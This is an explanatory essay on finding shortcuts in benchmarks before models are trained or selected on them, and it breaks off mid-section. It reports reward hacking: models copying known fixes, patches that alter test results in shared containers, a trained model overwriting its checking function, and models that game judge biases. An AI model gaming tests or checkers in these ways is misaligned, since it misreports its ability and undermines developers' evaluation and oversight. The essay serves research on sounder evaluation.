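# Finding shortcuts in a benchmark before models are trained or selected on it

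## What a shortcut is, and why it can stay hidden until a score is optimised

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scorer, the procedure that turns each attempt into a score. The scorer may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a script, or a second model acting as judge. AI developers run their models on benchmarks to track progress and compare systems, and many also train models on tasks of the same form. These uses all assume that a system with a high score has the skill the designers set out to measure, called the intended skill. A shortcut is any way to earn credit from the scorer that does not require the intended skill.

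A shortcut can remain in a benchmark for a long time and do almost no harm, because existing systems rarely happen to use it. Training a model on the score, or selecting the highest scorer from many candidates, can then make the shortcut the usual way to pass. A designer who finds it before that happens can repair the benchmark with little work. Later, published results also need correcting, and trained models may have learned to use the shortcut.

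### SWE-bench, a running example

SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used test of programming ability, built from the public history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A GitHub user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an "issue", and a programmer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change that the project's maintainers may merge into the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

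In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to produce a patch (a set of edits). The scorer applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests check the repair, and the others (a median of 51 per task) check that the patch has not broken something that used to work. A task is resolved if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

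Most published results now refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked. It was released in August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and by early 2026 the top score was 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research institute, once described the subset's error rate as relatively low, but its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

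The harness is the code that prompts the model, gives it tools and memory, and collects its output. It determines what the model can read and change during an attempt, so a shortcut can be available in one harness but not in another, even when the tasks and tests are the same.

### Why a shortcut needs a stated skill

Whether a method counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is for. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) study tests of vision and count any pattern that makes the image unnecessary as a shortcut. For example, a model that knows the usual dimensions of refrigerators can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without looking at the image. Using that knowledge is a shortcut in a test of vision, but it would be the intended skill in a quiz on household goods.

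The same doubt applies to whole benchmarks. On MMMU, a set of knowledge-heavy questions with images, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. Whether it is a defect depends on whether MMMU is meant to test subject knowledge or the ability to interpret images. Brown and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether to rewrite such questions or accept them.

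The data also can't show which rule is the intended one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned positions. One could also sort these pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on test pictures that resemble the training pictures, and nothing in the pictures marks shape as the right one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

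Their definition of a shortcut is narrower than the one above. It covers only decision rules that do well on data like the training data and fail on data of a different kind. That suits image classifiers, but a programming agent can also raise its score by means that have little to do with the question, so the wider definition is more useful for agent benchmarks.

The skill SWE-bench is intended to measure is less obvious than it looks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid maintainers to review patches by five models alongside the original human ones, and found that many patches that pass the tests would not be merged. A clumsy patch that works is a fair pass if the intended skill is fixing defects, but if it is doing the job of a project contributor, the scorer measures only part of the skill, and a model can get full marks while neglecting the rest.

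### Where shortcuts lie

Some shortcuts are regularities in the questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, where some questions ask which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them. A model that has learned such a pattern can do well on those questions without looking at the video or image. The question can also contain the answer, so that a model can simply copy it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of SWE-bench and its leaderboards, cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an agent running GPT-4, in which the issue text included the complete solution in 32.67% of cases.

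Other shortcuts lie in the scorer. SWE-bench runs the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that these files may not cover everything a patch can affect, so a patch can break untested behaviour and still pass. In the analysis of 251 patches, 12.75% were wrong but passed. A study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which *What's in a Benchmark?* also cites, found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong on average. Most of these wrong patches were probably genuine attempts at a fix whose errors the tests missed, but training on the test result would reward them exactly as it rewards a correct repair.

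A scorer is weaker still if the attempt being scored can change the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that SWE-bench runs its tests in the same container (a sealed-off software environment) as the submitted patch and relies on the results from that container, so a patch can alter the results without fixing anything. The same researchers' audit of ten agent benchmarks produced working exploits for all ten.

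Scorers can also reject correct work. OpenAI audited 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, the tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. (Wang and colleagues say the audit found tests that accept incorrect solutions, but OpenAI did not report that.) A test that is too strict does not create a shortcut by itself, but it means that honest work earns nothing on that task, so if a shortcut exists there, it may be the only way to pass.

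The remaining shortcuts come from answers that a model can reach from the test environment. SWE-bench's tasks are old bugs in public projects, so a correct fix for each one already exists somewhere. Wang and colleagues describe IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. Roughly a quarter of its correct answers came from reading the project's history and copying the fix. A better scorer would not have caught this, because the copied patch does repair the bug. Cleaning up the local files is not enough either. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the next route after this clean-up was to look for the project and its reference solution on GitHub.

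Cursor, which makes a programming tool, responded with a stricter harness that removes the project's history before the agent starts and blocks most network access. Cursor says these restrictions apply only to evaluations built from old public code. It prefers evaluations on private code, where agents can use their tools as they would in a real job. Looking for an existing fix is good practice at work, but it is a shortcut in the benchmark because the benchmark is meant to test a different skill.

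### How contamination differs

Contamination means that a model has seen the test items during training. OpenAI, which now considers SWE-bench Verified increasingly contaminated, compares contamination to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. Contamination is a different problem from a shortcut, although both raise the score without improving the skill and people often treat them as one. A shortcut is part of the benchmark and the harness rather than a particular model's training data, so a model that has never seen any of the items can still use it.

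Different shortcuts also need different remedies. Jimenez and colleagues designed their collection process so that they could keep adding new issues and test a model on issues more recent than its training data. New issues stop a model from relying on memorised answers, but not from exploiting thin tests or an open environment if the new tasks have them too. Patterns in the questions can also recur in a new set. Brown and colleagues point out that training data from the same question generator carries the same patterns, so a model can learn them without access to the test set.

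It can be hard to tell from a single transcript whether a model memorised an answer or looked it up, since a reference patch looks the same either way. A harness like Cursor's helps by removing the answers a model could look up, which leaves only the ones it has memorised.

### Why a rare shortcut barely moves the score

A language model can respond differently each time it attempts the same task. Researchers who train models call the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses, a policy, and they call each complete sampled attempt a rollout. A shortcut may appear in only one rollout out of a hundred. The exploitable share is the fraction of a benchmark's tasks that can be passed through a known shortcut, and the exploit rate is the fraction of a given system's attempts that use one. A shortcut is latent if it exists in the benchmark but the systems now being tested seldom or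 never use it.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model solves 40 of them honestly. Of the other 60, 30 have a shortcut. If the model takes the shortcut on those 30 tasks with probability *e*, and the shortcut always works, then

expected score = 40 + 30 × *e*.

The expected score is 40.3 at an exploit rate of 1% on those tasks and 70 at a rate of 100%, although the model is no better at the intended skill. The last column of the table gives the chance that one complete run of the benchmark, with a single independent attempt per task, contains no use of the shortcut.

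| Exploit rate on the 30 tasks | Expected score | Chance of a run with no shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 40.03 | 97% |
| 1% | 40.3 | 74% |
| 10% | 43 | 4% |
| 100% | 70 | 0% |

At a rate of 1%, an auditor who read every transcript of one run would see no use of the shortcut about three times in four. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need about 300 attempts on the exploitable tasks, or ten full runs, and would then have to recognise it. The shortcut can't be detected from the score either, because 0.3 points is far smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

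The example may make the score look more accurate than it is, because it assumes that the model keeps solving the same 40 tasks without shortcuts. If some of those tasks also have a shortcut, the model may start using it, and the number of tasks it really solves would fall below 40 while the score stayed at 70. Shortcuts accounted for about a quarter of IQuest-Coder-V1's 81.4% score, or about 20 points, but the model might have solved some of those tasks without them. Its score without shortcuts would therefore have been between about 61% and 81%.

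Optimisation pressure, meaning any process that favours higher scores on the benchmark, moves a model from the second row of the table to the last. Such processes include tuning prompts and harnesses, choosing among models or saved versions of a model, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that earn reward. When a model earns its score or reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking.

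The general pattern is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote his original claim that a pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". They add that the importance of the effect depends on how strongly the stand-in measure is optimised.

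### Habits from other training

"Before optimisation" means before optimisation on a particular benchmark. Even if a designer keeps a new benchmark entirely private, the first model to attempt it may look for shortcuts. Wang and colleagues write that reward hacking now appears in frontier models without overfitting to the benchmark, and they cite METR's observation that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it spontaneously in evaluation runs. They also warn that models which learn to game evaluations carry those strategies into new settings.

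A model trained on thousands of other programming tasks, some with loose tests or an answer left in the files, may have learned to inspect the tests and search for the answer first. On an unfamiliar benchmark, such a model would start well above the 1% in the example. A shortcut that was latent for last year's models can therefore be in regular use by this year's, even though nobody has changed the benchmark or trained on it.

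A low exploit rate in today's systems is therefore weak evidence that the next system's rate will also be low. The exploitable share is steadier because it depends on the tasks, the scorer and the harness. An auditor can start to estimate it before any model exploits the flaw.

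## How reinforcement learning makes a rare shortcut common

In reinforcement learning, the scorer supplies the reward, and researchers call it a verifier. It often returns only pass or fail, so an exploit that passes earns the same reward as an honest solution. The model doesn't have to look for a shortcut on purpose, because one that it finds by chance becomes a little more likely after it passes. Choosing among finished models by their scores also favours shortcuts, but only those that some candidate already uses. Reinforcement learning can take a shortcut from one attempt in a thousand to nearly every attempt.

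### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this kind of training, and DeepSeek used it for its R1 model. The model attempts each task several times, and the attempts at one task form a group. GRPO then gives every attempt an "advantage", which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

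The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard programming task. Fifteen fail and earn 0, and one passes by using a shortcut and earns 1. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortcut an advantage of about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26, so the shortcut carries as much weight as the fifteen failures together. If eight of the 16 attempts had passed, each pass would have had an advantage of only +1.

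For pass/fail rewards, the advantage of a pass is √(failures/passes). Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that the formula depends only on these counts, so a lucky guess gets the same weight as a reasoned answer. On a question with four options, random guessing should produce about four correct answers in a group of 16. A group with only one correct answer has done worse than guessing, but that answer still gets an advantage of +3.87.

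A model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 38.5% on four tests with limited answer sets when trained with GRPO, and 43.1% when trained with an alternative that gives every pass the same weight. Its average on four open-answer tests hardly changed. This is what one would expect if GRPO had been rewarding guesses, but the evidence is indirect, because a higher score on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that the model guesses less.

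A shortcut has to appear before training can reinforce it. If 0.1% of attempts use a shortcut, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one that does, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. A training step usually covers many groups, and with 64 groups of 16, or 1,024 attempts, the chance rises to 64% per step. When only one attempt in a group passes, its advantage is also higher in larger groups, reaching +7.94 in a group of 64.

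If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a group in which most attempts score alike adds little to the update, however many of them were wrong. So if a model never solves a task honestly, training on that task has no effect until an attempt succeeds through a shortcut, and then it reinforces only the shortcut.

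### What training with a KL penalty aims at

Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the initial model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With this penalty, one can work out exactly which distribution of responses is best.

For a given task, let π₀(y) be the initial probability of response y, π(y) its new probability, and r(y) its reward. The training objective is

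Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the expected reward, the second is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each π(y), using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

r(y) − β [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] − λ = 0

This makes log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equal to r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Hence

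π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In short, π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same result by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to this distribution. That divergence is zero only when the two are equal, so there is no other maximum.

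With pass/fail rewards, training multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the initial model. If the model initially exploits a task with probability *p* and solves it honestly with probability *q*, exploits make up *p*/(*p* + *q*) of its passes both before training and at the optimum. But at the optimum, nearly all attempts pass.

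The three tasks in the table have the same shortcut and the same initial exploit rate. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of passing by about 22,000.

| Honest success rate before training | Exploit rate before training | Exploits as a share of passes | Exploit rate at the optimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% | 87% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

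The exploit rate rises most on hard tasks. On the hardest task in the table it rises from 0.1% to 87%, while on the easiest it only triples. In the earlier example of a 100-task benchmark, the model never solved the 30 exploitable tasks honestly, so *q* is zero and every pass on those tasks is an exploit. Overly strict tests, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, also lower *q*.

### Why real training departs from the optimum

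Dymetman shows that without a KL penalty, which some developers leave out, a pass/fail objective has no single best solution. A model that always uses one shortcut gets the same score as a model that solves every task honestly in many different ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), an analysis of repeated GRPO updates, finds that a success rate of 100% is almost always a stopping point, but that rate can include passes by shortcut. Whether the model ends up using shortcuts or honest solutions then depends on the course of training.

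One influence is that frequent responses get more reinforcement simply because the model samples them more often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised model with a separate adjustable number for each outcome. For two outcomes with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and equal rewards, they find that

rate of change of log(*p*₁/*p*₂) = *a* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

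where *a* is the amount by which the reward exceeds the current average. The more common outcome pulls ahead although it earns no more. Starting from the rates in the table and following this equation until 90% of attempts pass, the exploits' share of passes rises from 91% to 99.9% on the hardest task and falls from 0.33% to 0.07% on the easiest. The gap between hard and easy tasks becomes even wider.

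This calculation treats all honest solutions as one outcome. If a model's honest solutions vary widely while its exploits are nearly identical, the exploit could be the most common single response even on a task the model usually solves honestly. How far that matters depends on how much learning one honest solution helps with the others.

Sinha and colleagues say that their equation also holds with a KL penalty. This seems inconsistent with the derivation above, because the penalty changes the objective. Their claim also conflicts with a small experiment in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026). Nicolicioiu and colleagues rewarded two separate groups of actions equally, and GRPO kept using both groups at every penalty strength above zero they tried. However, they note that training on a model's own attempts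 tends to narrow its responses in practice.

A limited network may also be unable to reach the ideal distribution, and then a weak penalty favours reliability. Dymetman shows that when β is small, a distribution that passes more often scores higher on the objective, almost regardless of how far it has moved from the initial model. In his example with five possible outputs, a distribution that passes 98% of the time scores higher than one that passes 93%, although the second stays much closer to the initial proportions among passing outputs. By the same reasoning, a shortcut that works every time can score higher than an honest method that sometimes fails.

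The derivation's most important simplification is that it treats each task separately, so an exploit on one has no effect on the others. A real model uses one set of parameters for many tasks, so reinforcing an exploit on one task affects the others too. Correct solutions to two programming problems may have little in common, but a shortcut in a shared scorer can look almost the same on both. If the shortcut works on every task, training on any of them reinforces it.

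Suppose that training on hard tasks raises the exploit rate on every task from 0.1% to 10%. On the task that the model solves legitimately 30% of the time, exploits would then make up 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, of passes, up from 0.33%, even though the model was already learning to solve that task without them.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measure how much an update that favours one response also raises the probability of another. On a set of mathematics problems, two solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than two that used different methods. They compared only solutions to the same problem, so their measurements don't show how strongly a method carries over to other problems.

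### Early experiments with flawed rewards

Researchers had seen this pattern before they began training language models on pass/fail tests. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings, including traffic control and blood glucose management, with rewards that differed slightly from the real goal. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and did worse on the real goal. One traffic simulation rewarded the cars' average speed, although the goal was short journeys. Larger networks learned to keep cars waiting on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway moved fast. In some settings, the behaviour changed abruptly once the agent passed a certain capability level.

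In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward models, which developers use to imitate human preferences. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score fitted the formula *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial language model and *a* and *b* are constants. Among the smaller reward models, the larger ones allowed more improvement before the decline. A KL penalty didn't improve the large model's score at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping training early.

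Many developers have since turned to tests and answer keys, which avoid the errors of a learned reward model but can have their own flaws. Experiments have also become more specific. Gao and colleagues measured the combined effect of all the errors in a reward model, while researchers now often plant one known shortcut and record when the model being trained starts to use it.

### How fast a rare shortcut spreads

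In one such experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They built in a design error that let the model's code replace the function meant to check it. The prompt gave the function's name but didn't mention the flaw. The researchers ran the complete tests themselves, so they could tell exploits from correct solutions.

Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 attempts, so at that rate an attempted exploit would appear about once every four steps. Even so, the model found the flaw and began exploiting it within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it exploited the flaw in about 79% of its answers to test problems it had not trained on. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still tried to replace the checking function. A model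 trained on the same problems without the flaw stayed at about 0%.

The results on the test problems are good evidence that a shortcut spreads between tasks, because the model had never earned a reward on those problems. The 14% also show that the model used the shortcut even on problems it could solve. Late in some runs, exploits without a correct solution increasingly replaced these correct answers. This is expected, because an attempt that replaces the checker earns the reward whether or not its solution is correct.

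The same researchers tried withholding most of the reward from exploits that a monitor caught, but a monitor with 90% accuracy was not always enough. In one run that failed, a caught exploit received 0.5 points for correct formatting, the same as an honest failure, and an exploit the monitor missed received 3.5. The average reward for an exploit was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, still higher than the 0.5 for an honest failure. They calculated that a larger penalty would have reversed this, at the risk of discouraging more of the correct answers that the monitor wrongly flagged.

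Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested how a shortcut's starting rate affects how quickly it becomes common. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for including a particular word. It repeated the experiment with six words and recorded the hacking onset, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts use the shortcut.

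| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Hacking onset (training step) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | not within 100 steps (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity doesn't make a shortcut safe, because a rare one only takes longer to spread. The experiment supports this only down to a rate of 0.16%, and it doesn't show how long a much rarer shortcut would take. The three lowest rates are also uncertain, because they match counts of one, two and three stories in a sample of 640 and could easily have come out in a different order. The words also differ in how easily they fit a story, as well as in frequency. "Copper" fits naturally into a forest story, but the model changed its stories considerably to include "Tuesday".

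In related runs on structured writing tasks, the word's frequency stayed near zero at first, climbed to about half of all responses over roughly 20 steps, and then levelled off near its maximum. Differences in the hidden reward within a group were largest within two steps of the halfway point. As in the GRPO example, the algorithm has little to compare when almost none or almost all of the attempts use the shortcut. The variance of a yes/no reward with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. A low exploit rate partway through training can therefore be the start of a steep rise, but predicting when the rise will begin takes more than one measurement.

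### How the difficulty of the honest task matters

Prime Intellect also changed the difficulty of the writing task while keeping the hidden reward for using the word "silver". The model's reward combined this hidden score with a visible score for following the instructions.

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Hacking onset (training step) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfy every instruction | stayed near 0 | 38 |
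| Satisfy only the easiest instruction | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Satisfy any one instruction | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| All instructions, scored as an average | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven instructions, scored as an average | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The shortcut spread fastest when the honest task was almost impossible, as the calculation of *p*/(*p* + *q*) would suggest. But it also spread faster on tasks the model had already solved than on tasks where it could still improve. Prime Intellect's explanation is that an honest task with room for improvement provides a strong training signal of its own, so less of the update goes to the shortcut.

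The result for easy tasks depends on how Prime Intellect combined the rewards, because the hidden word earned extra points even when a response already followed all the instructions. On a pass/fail benchmark, an exploit can't score higher than an honest solution, so training on easy tasks does little to reinforce exploits. Benchmarks that add up points for several criteria are closer to Prime Intellect's setup. On these, a model can still gain points from a flawed criterion long after it has learned to satisfy the others.

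The company also told the model not to use the letter "v", which should have blocked the shortcut because "silver" contains one. The model adopted the word even faster, apparently because the rule was hard to follow in general and the visible score stopped improving. The model was small, the reward was simple, and Prime Intellect doesn't report repeated runs for each setting, so the exact order of the five onsets may not hold elsewhere.

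### Finding a shortcut and learning to use it

Scores from judging models have less obvious shortcuts. A judge may prefer certain words or a confident tone, and it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects that preference or better quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training environment called CHERRL that separates the two. One judge scores the quality of a response against a list of criteria. A second judge adds 0.5 points if the response has a chosen feature. The model trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

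Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. On each dataset they tested four biases: towards particular words, a blessing or reassuring tone, self-praise, and a fixed structure. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. It didn't learn the tone bias on VerInstruct or the structure bias on HealthBench, perhaps because those features were too rare in its responses for it to find them in the time available.

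The starting step varied from 68 to 478 among the six. Wang, Hao and colleagues define it differently from Prime Intellect, as the step at which the total had diverged from the quality score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses. To explain the variation in starting step, they checked whether, in the first 60 steps, responses with the feature were more likely to be good. An odds ratio above 1 means they were more likely to be good, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely.

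| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of exploitation (training step) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The model adopted features earlier when they tended to appear in good responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on quality also made these features more common, which gave the model more chances to earn the extra points. They call this property of a bias its discoverability. The pattern is clear within each dataset, but it is based on six training runs, and other differences between the biases could contribute to it.

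The researchers treat how quickly a model uses a bias after finding it as a separate property, called exploitability. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose steeply after the start. The exception was the structure bias on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, almost regardless of the size of the bonus. When asked directly to produce each feature, the untrained model produced the required structure only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three. The model apparently had trouble producing the structure even when it was rewarded for doing so.

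The self-praise bias took longest to appear and reduced performance on the health questions the most. The model's HealthBench score started at 42.8, rose to 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias.

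## How choosing models and harnesses by score rewards shortcuts

A developer can benefit from a benchmark's shortcuts without training on the benchmark or knowing that the shortcuts exist. During a training run, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and often release the one with the highest score. They also try many prompts and harnesses and keep those that score best. Unlike reinforcement learning, selection doesn't change the candidates, but it favours those that use shortcuts most, and this alone can account for most of the winner's lead.

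### The best of 20 checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints of one model, whose scores differ for two independent reasons. Differences in the intended skill produce a standard deviation of 1 point, and differences in shortcut use produce a standard deviation of 3 points. Shortcut use doesn't have to vary much to have this effect. In the earlier benchmark of 100 tasks, 30 of which had a shortcut, the 3 points would arise if the checkpoints' exploit rates on those 30 tasks had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

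The variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the scores is 1² + 3² = 10 and their standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16 points. How far the top scorer stands above the mean then depends on the number of candidates. Statisticians call the highest value in a sample an order statistic. For *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with density φ and cumulative distribution Φ, the highest draw has the density

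*n* φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹

because any of the *n* draws can be the one at x, and the other *n* − 1 must all lie below it. The mean of this distribution is about 1.87 for 20 draws. The top checkpoint is therefore 1.87 × 3.16, or about 5.9 points, above the average checkpoint.

When two independent normal quantities add up to a known total, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance. Skill accounts for 1/10 of the variance and shortcuts for 9/10, so about 0.6 points of the lead come from skill and 5.3 from shortcuts. Shortcuts contribute nine times as much to the lead as skill does, although their standard deviation is only three times as large.

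| Number of checkpoints | Average lead of the top scorer | From shortcuts | From skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |

If the developer could select on skill directly, the best of 20 checkpoints would be 1.87 points more skilled than the average. Selecting on the score gets less than a third of that improvement, even though the chosen checkpoint scores 5.9 points above the average.

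These figures assume normal distributions, but a checkpoint often either learns a shortcut fully or doesn't learn it at all. Suppose instead that each checkpoint has a 5% chance of having learned a shortcut worth 13.8 points, which also gives a standard deviation of 3. The chance that at least one of the 20 has learned it is then 64%, and one that has will almost certainly win, however unskilled it is. The average lead rises to about 9 points, of which about 8 come from the shortcut.

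Skill and shortcut use may be negatively correlated. A checkpoint that relies on shortcuts may solve fewer tasks without them, as in the training runs where exploits replaced correct answers. With the normal distributions above, if the correlation is below −1/3, the checkpoint with the highest score is on average less skilled than one picked at random.

Scores also depend on luck, because some checkpoints happen to do well on these particular tasks. Suppose luck adds a third independent component with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top scorer's average lead becomes 7.0 points, with 4.5 from shortcuts, 2.0 from luck and 0.5 from skill. If the developer tests the winner again on new tasks of the same kind, the luck disappears and the average lead falls to 5.0 points. Shortcuts that also work on the new tasks still account for 4.5 of those points, so even a careful developer might mistake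 the lead for real improvement.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Companies have selected models in this way for a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision.

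Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates scores, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is on average higher than a single estimate. Their simulations give two figures for the inflation that don't agree, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. By the calculation above, the first would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the standard deviation assumed.

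They also ran two small tests on the live leaderboard. The same model, submitted twice under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error for the identical entries were around 20 points. If these are 95% margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. The margins of error for the two different versions also overlap.

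LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the simulated variance was arbitrary, and estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also says the boost shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model. If a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because LMArena operates the leaderboard and several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on it.

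LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. It also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That argument holds if voters reward the intended skill. But if voters favour a confident tone, for example, a company that tests 27 versions will tend to pick one that sounds confident, and new voters with the same taste will confirm the choice.

Neither side's figures separate these effects, but one experiment suggests that some gains may be specific to this kind of test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items scored by a model, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond.

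The operator had earlier defended itself by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This rule stops a company from advertising one version's score while releasing another. But Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, found the defence disappointing, because a company could still test dozens of versions and publish only the highest scorer.

### Why reused test sets held up

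Well-known evidence suggests that selecting on a test does little harm. For about a decade, researchers tuned and compared image classifiers on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each collection, using images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions.

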